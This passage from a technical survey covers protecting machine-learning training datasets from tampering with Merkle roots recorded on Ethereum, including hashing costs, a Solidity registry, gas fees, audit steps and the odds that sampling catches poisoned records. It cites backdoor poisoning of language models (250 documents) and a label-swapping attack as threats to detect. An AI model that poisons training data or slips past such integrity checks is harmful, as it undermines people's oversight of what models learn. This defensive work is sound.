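Here id is the clip's identifier, y is its label, and the two h values are the digests of the sound file and of the spectrogram made from it. If somebody changes a label, the mismatch identifies the affected clip, whereas with one leaf per file, as in the five-object example, it would show only that `labels.csv` had changed.

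The weakness is that the formula joins the identifier id and the label y without recording the length of either. The two digests don't have this problem because each is always 32 bytes long. Suppose a road-sign dataset numbers its classes from 0 to 42. A photograph with the identifier `sign1` and the label `12` gives the text `sign112`, and so does one with the identifier `sign11` and the label `2`. An attacker could edit both fields of the record, leave the photograph alone, and move it from class 12 to class 2 without changing the leaf.

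This would work only if the new identifier does not belong to another photograph and the record keeps its place in the order of the tree. It would fail on Dahme's own data, whose six classes are car, tram, truck, bus, motorcycle and bicycle. None of these words is the ending of another, so only one division of the text gives a valid label. Single-digit codes would be safe for the same reason, but the formula becomes unsafe when someone reuses it for a dataset with ten or more numbered classes.

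The usual remedy is to write each field's length before it. The two records above then become `5:sign12:12` and `6:sign111:2`, which differ. Another is to hash each variable-length field first, which turns it into 32 bytes. Tadi and colleagues do this with the object's key.

### Identifiers that do not depend on the content

A root also fails to protect the data if the owner computes it from the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues describe a training ledger, a record meant to link a dataset to the model trained on it. When they introduce their Merkle tree, its leaves are hashes of the documents, and they correctly note that any change to a document would change the root. The ledger itself, however, starts from a root over the list of document IDs:

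dataset root = MerkleRoot(id₁, …, idₙ)

To check the dataset, an auditor recomputes this root from the IDs and compares it with the recorded one. If the IDs are ordinary names such as `doc-0017`, someone with write access to the storage could replace a document's whole text, perhaps with one of the trigger phrases from the backdoor experiments, without changing its ID or the root. The check would detect documents added to or removed from the list, but not changes to a document's text.

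The paper does not specify how the IDs are assigned. If each ID is the SHA-256 digest of its document, the root depends on the content, because a changed document should have a different ID. Even then, the auditor must hash each stored document and compare the result with its ID, because recomputing the root from a list of IDs shows only that the list is unchanged. Similarly, Tadi and colleagues make the verifier download the object, because a provider that had altered or lost it could otherwise keep returning the original digest.

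### How long it takes to hash 10 TB

Hashing a large dataset takes minutes or hours, depending on the processor and the function. The benchmarking project eBASH measures the work in processor cycles per byte, so the time on one core is

time = number of bytes × cycles per byte ÷ cycles per second

In eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026), SHA-256 took 2.05 cycles per byte on long inputs, running on a 2024 Intel processor at 2.2 GHz. At that rate, hashing 10 TB (10^13 bytes) would take 10^13 × 2.05 ÷ (2.2 × 10^9), or about 9,300 seconds. BLAKE3, a newer function whose standard digest is also 32 bytes, took 1.04 cycles per byte. eBASH's *Measurements of NISTLWC hash candidates on one machine* (2026) reports a second set of tests, run on an AMD desktop processor at 3.8 GHz.

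| Processor | Function | Cycles per byte | Speed on one core | Time for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core 5 210H, 2.2 GHz | SHA-256 | 2.05 | 1.07 GB/s | 2 h 35 min |
| Intel Core 5 210H, 2.2 GHz | BLAKE3 | 1.04 | 2.12 GB/s | 1 h 19 min |
| AMD Ryzen 7 7700, 3.8 GHz | SHA-256 | 2.02 | 1.88 GB/s | 1 h 29 min |

The SHA-256 figure is consistent with the cloud-storage experiment, in which Tadi and colleagues hashed 441.66 MiB in 455 milliseconds on a 2.1 GHz server processor. That is about 1.02 GB per second, so 10 TB would take about 2 hours 44 minutes.

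These speeds depend on special instructions for SHA-256 that many recent processors have. In CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks*, the operating system's version of SHA-256, which uses the instructions, was about 4.5 times as fast as software that does not. At that ratio, the hour and a half on the AMD chip in the table would become more than six and a half hours. The instructions also explain why MD5, an old and broken function that many download pages still use, took 4.52 cycles per byte on the Intel chip, more than twice as many as SHA-256. Some functions on eBASH's list are much faster than BLAKE3, such as komihash at 0.15 cycles per byte, but komihash is not a cryptographic hash function and gives no protection against someone trying to produce a matching file.

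BLAKE3 is faster than SHA-256 only for longer inputs. In the Intel tests, it took 3.57 cycles per byte for inputs of 1,536 bytes, against 2.15 for SHA-256, but it was faster at 4,096 bytes. BLAKE3 might therefore not speed up hashing for a dataset of short text records, and it would not do so for the inner nodes of the tree, which hash 65 bytes each. Hashing the nodes takes little time anyway. If the 10 TB consisted of ten million files of 1 MB, the tree would need about ten million node hashes, which would take roughly seven seconds at the speed of Tadi and colleagues' Python program.

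Several cores can share the work if the dataset has many files. The AMD chip's eight cores together would hash 10 TB in about 11 minutes if each kept up its speed and the data arrived fast enough. Cores cannot share the work of computing one file's SHA-256 hash, because each 64-byte block depends on the result of the one before. They can with BLAKE3, which hashes chunks of a file separately and combines the results in a tree. An owner who wants to keep SHA-256 can cut large files into pieces and give each piece its own leaf, which also lets a verifier check one piece without downloading the whole file.

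The network is often slower than the hashing. A connection of 10 gigabits per second delivers 1.25 GB per second, so transferring 10 TB takes 2 hours 13 minutes. One core of the AMD chip can hash the data faster than it arrives, so switching to BLAKE3 would save processor time but would not finish the check sooner. SHA-256 also has a practical advantage because Ethereum has a built-in function for it, which contracts can use to check Merkle proofs.

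## Recording the hash in a smart contract

The data owner now has to store the Merkle root, the digest that depends on every file, where the cloud provider cannot change it. The contract that holds it can be short. Tadi and colleagues wrote theirs in fewer than 87 lines of Solidity, the usual programming language for Ethereum contracts.

### A minimal registry

This sketch follows the same design, without the optional functions:

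```solidity
contract DatasetRegistry {
    struct Record {
        bytes32 root;      // slot 1
        uint64  count;     // slot 2
        uint64  time;      // slot 2
        uint64  version;   // slot 2
        address owner;     // slot 3
    }

    mapping(bytes32 => Record) records;

    event Registered(bytes32 indexed name, uint64 version,
                     bytes32 root, uint64 count);

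    function register(bytes32 name, bytes32 root, uint64 count) external {
        Record storage r = records[name];
        if (r.owner == address(0)) r.owner = msg.sender;
        require(r.owner == msg.sender, "not the owner");
        r.root = root;
        r.count = count;
        r.time = uint64(block.timestamp);
        r.version += 1;
        emit Registered(name, r.version, root, count);
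    }

    function get(bytes32 name) external view returns (Record memory) {
        return records[name];
    }
}
```

The owner of the road-sign dataset calls `register` with a name such as `road-signs`, the root, and the number of files. If the name is new, the contract stores the caller's address, `msg.sender`, as the owner. Every later call for that name must come from the same address. Otherwise the `require` line stops the transaction and undoes its changes, so a cloud provider without the owner's key cannot replace the root.

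A successful call also stores the block's timestamp and raises the version number by one. The last line of `register` emits an event, an entry in the blockchain's log that programs outside the chain can watch for. An owner who subscribes to these events will find out if someone else registers a new root.

Anyone can call `get`. Because it changes nothing, a single node can run it without a transaction or a fee. The contract does not record where the data is stored, so the verifier must get the location from another source.

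The sketch keeps only the latest root. When the owner adds photographs and registers version 2, the new root overwrites the old one, which then survives only in the event log, and some nodes do not keep the full log. A trainer who wants to check a model built on version 1 would have to find that log entry. The contract could instead store each root under its version number. This uses new storage for every version but lets a trainer look up the version 1 root directly.

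Tadi and colleagues add two functions. One checks a Merkle proof inside the contract, which would let another contract act on the result, for example by paying a photographer whose picture is in the dataset. The other records the result of an audit, with the time, the number of files checked and the number that failed. Anyone can act as auditor, so an entry shows what one address reported but does not prove that the audit took place.

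### Counting storage slots

Ethereum contracts keep their data in slots of 32 bytes. A transaction costs 21,000 gas before it does anything, and writing to an empty slot costs another 22,100. Counting the new slots therefore gives a good estimate of the cost:

gas ≈ 21,000 + 22,100 × number of new slots

The cheapest useful record is a single root. *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka* (Sie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of recording farm sensor data, measured 45,507 gas for storing one root. The estimate of 43,100 is lower because it leaves out the gas for sending the root to the network and running the code.

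The contract of Tadi and colleagues fills three storage slots, like the sketch, because the count, time and version fit together in one. The estimate for a first registration is 87,300 gas. The measured figure was 91,863 gas, and it differed by no more than 24 gas between datasets of 100 and 10,000 files. Registering a new version used about 37,890 gas, because overwriting a used slot takes 5,000 gas, compared with 22,100 for filling an empty one.

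Careful packing saves a slot, so the whole record fits in two. An Ethereum address takes up 20 bytes, which leaves 12 bytes in its slot. Four of those bytes can hold a count of up to 4.3 billion files, five can hold the time, and three can hold the version number.

Larger records use proportionally more gas. In Alimoğlu (2026), *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, a contract for logging the steps of an AI pipeline stores eight fields, including four digests, and uses 216,998 gas per entry. Writing eight new storage slots would use 197,800 gas. The two figures match only roughly because small fields can share a slot and the contract also updates three lookup tables.

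Storing a digest for every file is far more expensive. Tadi and colleagues used 23,167,068 gas to store 1,000 digests over ten transactions. The digests would not fit in one transaction today, because an upgrade in December 2025 limited each transaction to 2^24 gas, or about 16.8 million. At the 22,780 gas per digest that Sie and colleagues measured, storing digests for a million photographs would take about 22.8 billion gas and fill 380 Ethereum blocks.

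Owners who want the list of digests on the public record can send all the digests as transaction data and have the contract compute and store only the root. Sie and colleagues measured 1,298,080 gas for 1,000 digests sent this way, about an eighteenth of the cost of storing them in slots. They estimate that Ethereum's "blobs", a cheaper space for bulk data, would reduce the cost to about 20 gas per digest. But nodes delete blobs after about 18 days, and contracts cannot read their contents, so somebody else would have to keep the list.

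### What it costs in money

The fee in dollars is

fee = gas × gas price in gwei × ether price in dollars × 10⁻⁹

CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) reports a median gas price of 0.062 gwei in a sample of 40 blocks on November 26, 2026. Ether was trading at about $1,400 in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Ether’s $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026). At these prices, registering a dataset in three slots costs 91,863 gas × 0.062 gwei × $1,400 × 10⁻⁹, or about $0.008.

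| What the transaction records | Source | Slot estimate | Measured gas | Fee on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root | Sie and colleagues | 43,100 | 45,507 | 0.4 cents |
| Root, count, time, version and owner | Tadi and colleagues | 87,300 | 91,863 | 0.8 cents |
| New version of the same dataset | Tadi and colleagues | 33,100 | about 37,890 | 0.3 cents |
| Eight fields | Alimoğlu | 197,800 | 216,998 | 1.9 cents |
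| 1,000 separate digests | Tadi and colleagues | 22,310,000 | 23,167,068 | $2.01 |

Deploying the registry contract took 627,612 gas, or about five cents. The owner pays this once, and other owners can use the same contract.

These fees are unusually low. Ether traded above $3,000 earlier in 2026, but its December 5 close was the lowest of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026). Gas is cheap because the network's capacity has grown faster than demand. Ethereum doubled its block gas limit from 30 million to 60 million between late 2024 and November 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein* (2026). Cost estimates that assume older prices can be far too high. Oda (2026) assumes 5 gwei and $4,000 per ether in *Attestream*, a system for selling streams of training data. At those prices the same registration costs $1.84,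 about 230 times as much.

Fees still jump suddenly. BTC-ECHO reported that users paid $6.58 million in fees on October 29, about 17 times the daily average for the third quarter. An owner who isn't in a hurry can set a maximum price and wait for fees to fall.

Ethereum's planned Glamsterdam upgrade includes a rule, EIP-8037, that will raise the cost of a new storage slot from 22,100 gas to 110,020, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin backs higher gas costs for creating accounts* (2026). Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, argues that the network can process many more transactions only if the data that every node must keep grows slowly. Developers kept the rule despite objections and expect the upgrade in late January or early February 2027, according to UA.News' *Ethereum developers retain data storage fee*. At the late-2026 gas price, the three-slot registration would then take about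 356,000 gas and cost three cents, and 1,000 separate digests would cost about $9.60. Overwriting an old root creates no new slot, so the fee for a new version should hardly change.

The fee stays small, but owners' scripts may break. A registration transaction with a gas limit of 100,000, which is enough in 2026, will run out of gas and fail after the upgrade.

### Fees on a rollup

A rollup is a separate chain that runs transactions itself and posts their data to Ethereum, so that many users share the cost. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a contract for Base, one of the largest rollups, to record each step of a programming session with an AI assistant. A typical entry used 103,282 gas, close to the cost of a dataset registration. Santos modelled the fee as

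fee = execution on the rollup + share of the cost of posting data to Ethereum

and arrived at $0.0018 to $0.0035 per entry, with ether at $3,000 and gas on the rollup at 0.005 gwei. Most of the variation comes from the second term, for which Santos assumed Ethereum gas prices between 15 and 100 gwei. The price in late November 2026 was more than 200 times lower than even the bottom of that range, which makes the second term close to zero. With ether at $1,400, the first term comes to about $0.0007.

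Registering a hash on a rollup costs perhaps a twelfth as much as on Ethereum, but saves less than a cent per registration. The saving matters to an owner who registers thousands of versions a day, or if Ethereum becomes expensive again. The rollup price is also less certain. Santos's last entry on Base's test network was priced at 1 gwei per unit of gas, 200 times the assumed price, and would have cost about 14 cents with ether at $1,400. Test networks have their own prices, though, so this is weak evidence about the price on the main network.

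### How long until the record is permanent

Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, so a registration usually appears in the chain within half a minute. Alimoğlu measured 10.9 to 17.8 seconds per entry on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. The owner should not rely on the record yet, because a competing version of the chain can still replace the newest blocks.

Finality is the point after which a block should no longer be reversed. Ethereum's validators, who lock up ether as a deposit, vote on the chain in rounds of 32 blocks, with each round lasting 6.4 minutes. A block becomes final after validators with at least two-thirds of the deposited ether agree in two successive rounds. This normally takes 13 to 19 minutes, depending on where in a round the block falls. To reverse a final block, validators holding at least a third of the deposits would have to vote for two conflicting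 chains, and the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who do that. The market report *Ether Kurs* (2026) puts total deposits at about 44.6 million ether, so the attackers would lose nearly 15 million ether, worth some $21 billion at $1,400 each.

A rollup confirms an entry sooner than Ethereum does, but takes at least as long to reach the same level of security. Base produces a block about every two seconds, and Santos recommends waiting for 12 blocks, or about 24 seconds, before relying on an entry. Until the rollup has posted the data to Ethereum and that Ethereum block is final, the owner is trusting the sequencer, the rollup operator's server that orders transactions. If the sequencer refuses to include a registration, the owner can submit it through Ethereum, which takes longer and costs more.

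The twenty minutes or so before a record becomes final can matter when a pipeline registers a dataset and starts training at once, but they rarely matter when training starts weeks later. The verifier's software can avoid the problem by requesting the contract's latest final state, which Ethereum nodes support, instead of its state in the latest block.

### A stolen owner key

Someone who steals the owner's private key can alter the photographs, compute the new root and register it as the next version. The contract accepts the transaction, and every later check against the latest root succeeds. Because the sketch has no function for changing the owner, the real owner cannot revoke the thief's access, and each can overwrite the other's registrations.

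The owner should therefore keep the key off machines that hold the cloud password, including those that run automated build jobs like the ones in the LiteLLM case. A hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, prevents an intruder from copying it. However, an intruder who controls a computer allowed to request signatures can still obtain them.

The owner can deal with that problem by registering the dataset from a multisignature contract instead of a personal address. The contract forwards a registration only when, say, two of three people have signed it. If one of them loses a key, the other two can replace it, and the address on record stays the same.

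Santos separates the administrator, who decides which addresses may add entries, from the holders of those addresses, who add entries with their own working keys. If someone steals a working key, the administrator withdraws its permission and authorizes a new one, and both changes appear as public events. The holder of the new key can then mark false entries as revoked, but this does not erase them. Santos recommends a multisignature contract for the administrator and a hardware module for the working key. In the test deployment, however, a single key held both roles, which Santos calls the deployment's weakest point.

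These measures leave a gap between the theft and its discovery. A contract can narrow it by delaying each new root, for example by two days, so that the owner has time to cancel a registration they did not make. Trainers can also protect themselves by recording the version number and root that the owner announced. If the contract then shows version 4 when the owner announced version 3, they should ask the owner about it before training.

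Better custody of the private key would not stop an attacker who could calculate it from the public key, as a sufficiently large quantum computer could do with the signatures Ethereum uses. The price of ether fell sharply on fears of such attacks in early December 2026, after the US National Security Agency advised a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography, according to *Ether Kurs*. UA.News reported that some researchers want Ethereum's next upgrade after Glamsterdam to focus on this cryptography. Roots that are already final would be much safer than the keys, provided the contract never overwrites them, because someone with a stolen key could add a false version but not remove the true one.

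### A contract whose code can change

The code at an Ethereum address does not normally change, but developers have a standard way around this. They store the data in a small contract called a proxy, which passes every call to a second contract containing the logic. An administrator can point the proxy at a different logic contract at any time. The switch leaves the address and the stored data unchanged, but the new logic can then alter the data.

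If the registry uses a proxy, an attacker who gains control of the administrator's key could install code that lets anyone overwrite a root, or that returns a false root for one dataset and correct roots for all the others. A verifier calling `get` could then receive the wrong root, even though the owner's key was safe and the chain worked as designed.

For a contract this simple, the best remedy is to leave out the proxy. A verifier can confirm that there is no proxy before trusting the registry, because public websites called block explorers show a contract's source code and check that it compiles to the code on the chain. A proxy is easy to recognise in the source code because it contains an instruction that runs another contract's code on the proxy's own data. If the owner insists on keeping the option to upgrade, a multisignature administrator and a delay of several days before any change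 would give verifiers time to notice and stop using the registry.

Because the contract's code cannot be changed, nobody can repair a mistake in it. Tadi and colleagues assume that the contract is correct, but a registry without the `require` line would let anybody replace any root. Even correct code can develop problems when the blockchain is upgraded. According to UA.News, the security firm ChainSecurity found about 200 problems in existing applications related to the Glamsterdam upgrade, 24 of which require new software or a move to new contracts. If a registry has to move, its owners can register their datasets in a new contract and announce the new address, which is inconvenient but visible to everyone.

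### A name that someone else claimed first

In the sketch, the first caller to use a name owns it. A stranger could register `road-signs` before the company does, or see the company's pending transaction and submit the same name with a higher tip. The contract would then reject the company's registration, and verifiers who look up `road-signs` would get the stranger's root.

The contract can prevent this by filing each record under the caller's address and the name together:

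```solidity
mapping(address => mapping(bytes32 => Record)) records;
// in register():
Record storage r = records[msg.sender][name];
```

A stranger can still register `road-signs`, but only under their own address, so nobody can take a name from anyone else. Alimoğlu uses this approach and allows one entry for each pair of recorder and identifier. The contract also no longer needs to store the owner's address, which is now part of the lookup, so a registration fills two slots instead of three. By the slot formula, this saves 22,100 gas today and 110,020 after Glamsterdam.

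The verifier then has to know the owner's address as well as the dataset's name. As Alimoğlu points out, two recorders can still make conflicting claims under one identifier, and the chain does not show which claim is correct. The owner must publish the address somewhere people already associate with the company.

### An address that comes with the data

Many datasets come with a text file that explains how to use them, and an owner might put the contract's address there. If that file is in the same bucket as the photographs, an intruder can alter the photographs, deploy a copy of the registry, register the new root in it and change the address in the text file. A verifier who follows the file's instructions will then get a match. At late-2026 prices, the two transactions would cost about six cents.

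An attacker who controls the cloud account can replace a checksum stored beside the data, and the blockchain does not stop them from replacing a contract address stored there too. The verifier therefore needs to get the name of the chain, the contract's address, the owner's address and the dataset's name from a source that the cloud account does not control. The owner can publish them in a paper or on the company's website, and a trainer can write them into the training program if that program is kept in a separate account. If the verifier does not know which chain to use, an attacker could send them to a test network, where registration is free.

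The four values rarely change, so the trainer needs to check them carefully only once. This is an advantage over publishing the root itself, which changes with every version.

### A dishonest node

Most people do not run an Ethereum node. Their software queries a company's node and accepts the answer, so that company, or anyone who has broken into its systems, can return a false root. Some cloud companies also offer access to blockchain nodes, so a verifier could get both the data and the root from the same provider. Tadi and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the auditor reads the chain correctly.

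The simplest remedy is to request the root from nodes run by several unrelated companies and stop if their answers differ. An attacker would have to control all of those nodes to avoid detection. The comparison also catches a node that returns an old root because it has fallen behind.

A verifier who runs a node does not have to trust any of these companies, but a full Ethereum node needs a large disk and constant upkeep. A light client needs much less because it downloads only the short block headers and checks validators' signatures on them. Each header contains the root of a tree of hashes covering all contract storage, so any node can prove what a slot holds by supplying the digests that link it to that root. The light client checks this proof the same way a verifier checks one photograph in a dataset. It will reject a false root, though a node can still refuse to answer.

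### A private chain run by the provider

A group of companies may prefer a permissioned chain to a public one. Oda notes that a permissioned chain costs almost nothing to use and lets its members control who validates transactions, while a public rollup is more neutral. But if the cloud provider runs all the nodes, it can rewrite the record and the data together, and the blockchain then protects the dataset no better than a hash kept in a text file in the provider's own storage.

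The blockchain's nodes need to belong to parties with different interests, such as the data owner, the trainer and an outside auditor. Many permissioned chains require more than two-thirds of the nodes to agree on each block. On such a chain, a provider that controls less than a third of the nodes can't change the record or block new entries. The members should also check where the nodes run, because if four companies each rent a node from the same cloud provider, that provider has access to all four machines.

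Alternatively, the members can copy the digest of the newest block to a public chain at regular intervals. Each block contains the digest of the one before, so if anyone later changed the history up to that point, it would no longer match the copy. Similarly, in the farm-sensor platform that Sie and colleagues describe, a consortium runs its own chain and posts Merkle roots of its records to Ethereum. At 45,507 gas per copy, one copy a day would cost about $1.45 a year. The provider could still rewrite entries made since the last copy, so a trainer should wait for the next copy before relying on a new registration.

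## Checking the data before training

A verifier who knows the contract's address and the dataset's name can compare the cloud copy with the registered root at any time. The check can cover one file, a random sample or the whole dataset.

### The steps of a check

Tadi and colleagues call a check of one file a targeted audit. It works like this:

1. Read the registered root R and the number of files n from the contract.
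2. Choose a position i between 1 and n. Ask the provider for the key at that position and its Merkle proof.
3. Download the file stored under that key. If the store returns nothing, record the file as missing and stop.
4. Hash the key and the downloaded content, and compute the leaf from the two digests.
5. Combine the leaf with the digests in the proof, one level at a time, to get a root R′.
6. Compare R′ with R. If they are equal, record the file as intact. If they differ, record it as modified.

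The verifier repeats steps 2 to 6 for every position in a full check, or for randomly chosen positions in a sampled check. The dataset passes only if every file checked is intact. In step 5, the verifier should work out from i and n which digests go on the left instead of accepting the provider's directions.

The verifier can detect a deleted file even though it cannot hash it. Suppose an intruder deletes `signs/0003.jpg`, the fourth of the five objects in the earlier example. The stored tree still lists its key, but a request for that key returns nothing. If the provider also removes the key from the tree, the contract still records five files, and the provider has no proof for the fourth position that leads to R. Listing the bucket's contents would not reveal the deletion, since the list shows only the remaining files.

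An intact file can be reported as "modified" if the provider sends a wrong proof or the stored copy of the tree is damaged. A file may also seem to be missing because the network failed or the verifier's password expired. Building a new tree from the files shows whether a file has changed, and repeating the request shows whether it is missing.

The procedure does not detect added files. It requests only the registered files, so a full check passes even if an intruder has put a new photograph, `signs/0005.jpg`, in the bucket. A training program that loads every file in the folder would then train on it. To avoid this, the trainer can load only the registered keys or rebuild the root from everything in the bucket. Rebuilding means listing the bucket, downloading every file, building a tree over all of them and comparing its top digest with R, which will not match if a file has been added. This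 needs no proofs from the provider, so it is simpler for anyone who is going to read the whole dataset. Tadi and colleagues measured the speed of rebuilding and confirmed that it catches altered and deleted files, but did not test added ones.

### The experiments of October 2026

Tadi and colleagues tested these checks on a single virtual machine with two processor cores, which ran an object store compatible with Amazon's S3, a private test blockchain and the verifier's program. They filled the store with synthetic datasets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 objects. Each object held between 1 KiB and 256 KiB of pseudo-random bytes, and the largest dataset totaled 442 MiB. After registering a root, they altered or deleted randomly chosen objects directly in the store, as a dishonest provider could, and then ran the checks. They restored the objects before each trial.

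Tadi and colleagues tested detection on the dataset of 1,000 objects. In one series, they flipped a single bit in each of 1 to 250 objects and ran a full check, with five runs at each of seven tampering levels. The checks found all 2,205 altered objects and raised no false alarms on the 32,795 untouched ones. In another series, they deleted between 1 and 100 objects at a time, and the checks reported all 830 deleted objects as missing. When they altered 20 objects and deleted 20 others at once, the checks classified every object correctly.

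A perfect score is expected, because a correct program should catch every change in the data it checks. The result shows that the program works, but it provides little evidence of how the scheme would perform against a dishonest provider. The component that supplied the Merkle proofs ran inside the verifier's own program and returned correct proofs. The software rejected forged proofs, but Tadi and colleagues tried these only in separate tests. They disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude to write the prototype and run the experiments, and they have published the code and the raw records.

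The timings are more informative. For the dataset of 10,000 objects, they were:

| Check | Time | Data downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| One object, with its proof | about 11 ms | 28.5 KiB |
| Random sample of 100 objects | 153 ms | 4.6 MiB |
| Full check, with a proof for each object | 14.3 s | 446 MiB |
| Rebuilding the root from all objects | 13.7 s | 442 MiB |
| Comparing all objects with a plain list of digests | 13.5 s | 442 MiB |

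A full check with proofs took about 6% longer than one using the plain list. In a full check of 1,000 objects, the program spent 94% of its time fetching them, 3.6% hashing and 1.2% on the proofs. A trainer has to fetch the data anyway, so the check adds little time.

Real cloud storage would be slower, because here the data never left the machine. An initial delay in the experiment gives an idea of how much slower. Every request first took about 44 milliseconds, whatever the size of the object, because of how the two programs exchanged messages. Tadi and colleagues corrected the server's settings, and the time fell to between 1 and 3.5 milliseconds. At 44 milliseconds per request, fetching a million road-sign photographs one after another would take about 12 hours, although a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry the 200 GB in under three minutes. A verifier would need to send many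 requests in parallel or store the photographs in larger files.

### The chance that a sample finds the change

A sampled check may miss an altered record. Suppose that a dataset has n separately stored records, that an intruder has altered t of them, and that the verifier picks c at random. There are C(n, c) ways to choose c records out of n. The check misses the alteration only if all c come from the n − t records that the intruder left alone, and there are C(n − t, c) ways for that to happen. Every choice is equally likely, so the chance of finding at least one altered record is

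P = 1 − C(n − t, c) / C(n, c)

If one of five records has been altered, six of the 10 possible samples of two records leave it out, so the chance of detection is 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

If t of the n items in a large dataset have been tampered with, each random pick misses them with a probability of about 1 − t/n. The probability that c picks all miss is about (1 − t/n)^c, which is close to e^(−ct/n). This falls to 5% when ct/n is about 3, so the verifier needs roughly 3n/t picks for a 95% chance of detection.

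The vehicle-sound attack altered 48 of about 9,600 records. If each record were a separate object in the store, checking a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of detecting the attack. Checking 600, or one record in sixteen, would have a 95.5% chance, which would be fairly safe.

The same method works badly for a large text collection. If 10 million documents included 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, a sample of 300 would have a 0.7% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check about 119,000 documents.

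| Records | Altered | Checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 48 | 300 | 78% |
| 9,600 | 48 | 600 | 95.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 250 | 300 | 0.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 250 | 119,000 | 95% |

Tadi and colleagues point out that the sample needed for a given chance of detection hardly grows with the dataset as long as the altered share stays the same. This applies to a storage provider that quietly deletes 1% of its customers' files to save space. But if an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the altered share shrinks as the dataset grows, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

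For a sample of 100 from 1,000 objects, 10 of them altered, the formula gives a 65.3% chance of detecting tampering, close to the measured 65.1%. The measured figure came from thousands of random samples drawn from the results of full checks, so the comparison tests the arithmetic more than the behaviour of a real store.

The chance of detecting tampering depends heavily on t, the number of altered objects, which the attacker can partly control. If the 48 labels changed in the vehicle-sound attack are all in one file, stored beside 9,600 recordings, the attacker alters a single object and t is 1. The formula then reduces to c/n, and a sample of 300 objects finds the change with a probability of about 3%. Text collections have the same problem if their owners pack many documents into each file. With 10 million documents in 10,000 files, an attacker could put all 250 poisoned documents in one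 file, and the verifier would have to check 9,500 files to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An easy remedy for the labels is to check the label file every time and sample only the recordings, since the file is small and affects every example. A packed text collection has no similarly obvious part to check every time.

Repeating a sampled check helps if the alteration stays in place. Two independent checks of 300 records would detect the change to the 48 records with a probability of about 95%, nearly the same as one check of 600. But if an intruder alters the records the night before training, only the last check can detect it. The provider must also be unable to predict the sample, or it could restore just those files before the check. Tadi and colleagues have the verifier draw the positions privately. They also mention a published method of deriving the positions from the digests of new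 blocks on the chain, which would let other people confirm that the verifier did not choose convenient files.

Sampled checks are useful during the weeks or months when the data sits in storage, because they can catch large losses early with little downloading or hashing. Immediately before training, a full check is better. The trainer is about to download all the data anyway, so sampling would save only the hashing.

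### Who runs the check

Checking data against a recorded hash is only as reliable as the party that makes the comparison. The design by Witanto and colleagues overlooks this. They record the hash in a smart contract because they do not trust the cloud provider, but the software that reads the hash and makes the comparison is part of the provider's own platform.

In this design, the user stores the dataset in IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network, and records its IPFS hash in the contract. The user then sends the hash to the platform's Integrity Module, which rejects the request if it differs from the hash in the contract. When the user asks for a model, the platform's AI service compares the hashes in the user's request, the contract and its own database. If all three match, it fetches the data, checks the user's signature on it and starts training.

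An honest platform would catch an intruder this way. Comparing three copies of a hash does not test the data itself, but the signature check does, because it uses a digest that the AI service computes from the data it has just fetched. A dishonest platform could skip both steps, train on other data and send the user the usual success message, and nothing in the contract would show that it had done so.

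Witanto and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for relying on an outside auditor whom everyone has to trust, and propose a blockchain as the replacement. The blockchain can take over the auditor's record-keeping but not the inspection of the data, which their architecture assigns to the provider.

Their evaluation would not have exposed the problem, because they did not alter a dataset to see whether the system would detect the change. They counted the encryption and signature operations in each procedure and multiplied the counts by benchmark times, which gave an estimated capacity of 88 million user registrations or logins a day. They also measured the gas that each contract function uses and estimated how many transactions a second the system could handle.

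The remedy is to make the comparison elsewhere. Anyone can read the contract, so the user could download the dataset and hash it on their own computer. Dahme gives the job to the trainer, whose program checks the root before loading any data and aborts if there is a mismatch. This makes sense because the trainer reads all the data anyway and is the first to suffer if it is bad. If the trainer is a contractor, the data owner has less reason to rely on the trainer's word and may want to run a check as well.

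Checks run by the provider are still useful. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content* (2025), customers can have Amazon's storage service compute checksums for billions of stored objects, without downloading them, and receive reports that "prove that your datasets remain intact over time". AWS's *Compute checksums* adds that customers can choose the algorithm and request a checksum of each full object. A customer who requests SHA-256 gets the content digest that goes into each leaf of Tadi and colleagues' tree, and can rebuild the root from those digests and the file names.

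This is a good defence against a thief with a stolen customer password, who can overwrite files but cannot make Amazon miscalculate a hash. The customer should send the reports to an account that the stolen password does not open. The check does not protect against the provider or an intruder who controls the provider's machines, so whether it is enough depends on whom the data owner fears. The cases of loose permissions and stolen keys suggest that thieves are the more common danger, and people may be more likely to run a check that does not require downloading the data.

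### Checking without downloading

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable data possession at untrusted stores*, introduced a way to check stored data without downloading it or trusting the provider. The provider has to prove that it still holds the original data, and the proof is short even if the data is very large.

The owner splits a file into blocks and treats each block as a large number. Before uploading, the owner uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account of the method, define the tag of block number i, whose content is bᵢ, as

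Tᵢ = (h(Wᵢ) × g^(bᵢ))^d mod N

N is the product of two large secret primes, g is a fixed public number, and d is a secret exponent. h(Wᵢ) is a hash of the block's position joined to a secret value, which ties the tag to that position. The owner uploads the blocks and tags and keeps only the keys, including an exponent e that cancels d.

To check the data, the owner randomly picks some blocks, a coefficient aᵢ for each of them, and a secret number s. The owner sends the provider the list of chosen blocks, their coefficients and g^s. The provider multiplies each chosen block by its coefficient and adds the results to get a number M. It also raises each block's tag to the power of that block's coefficient and multiplies the results to get a value T. It returns T and a hash of (g^s)^M.

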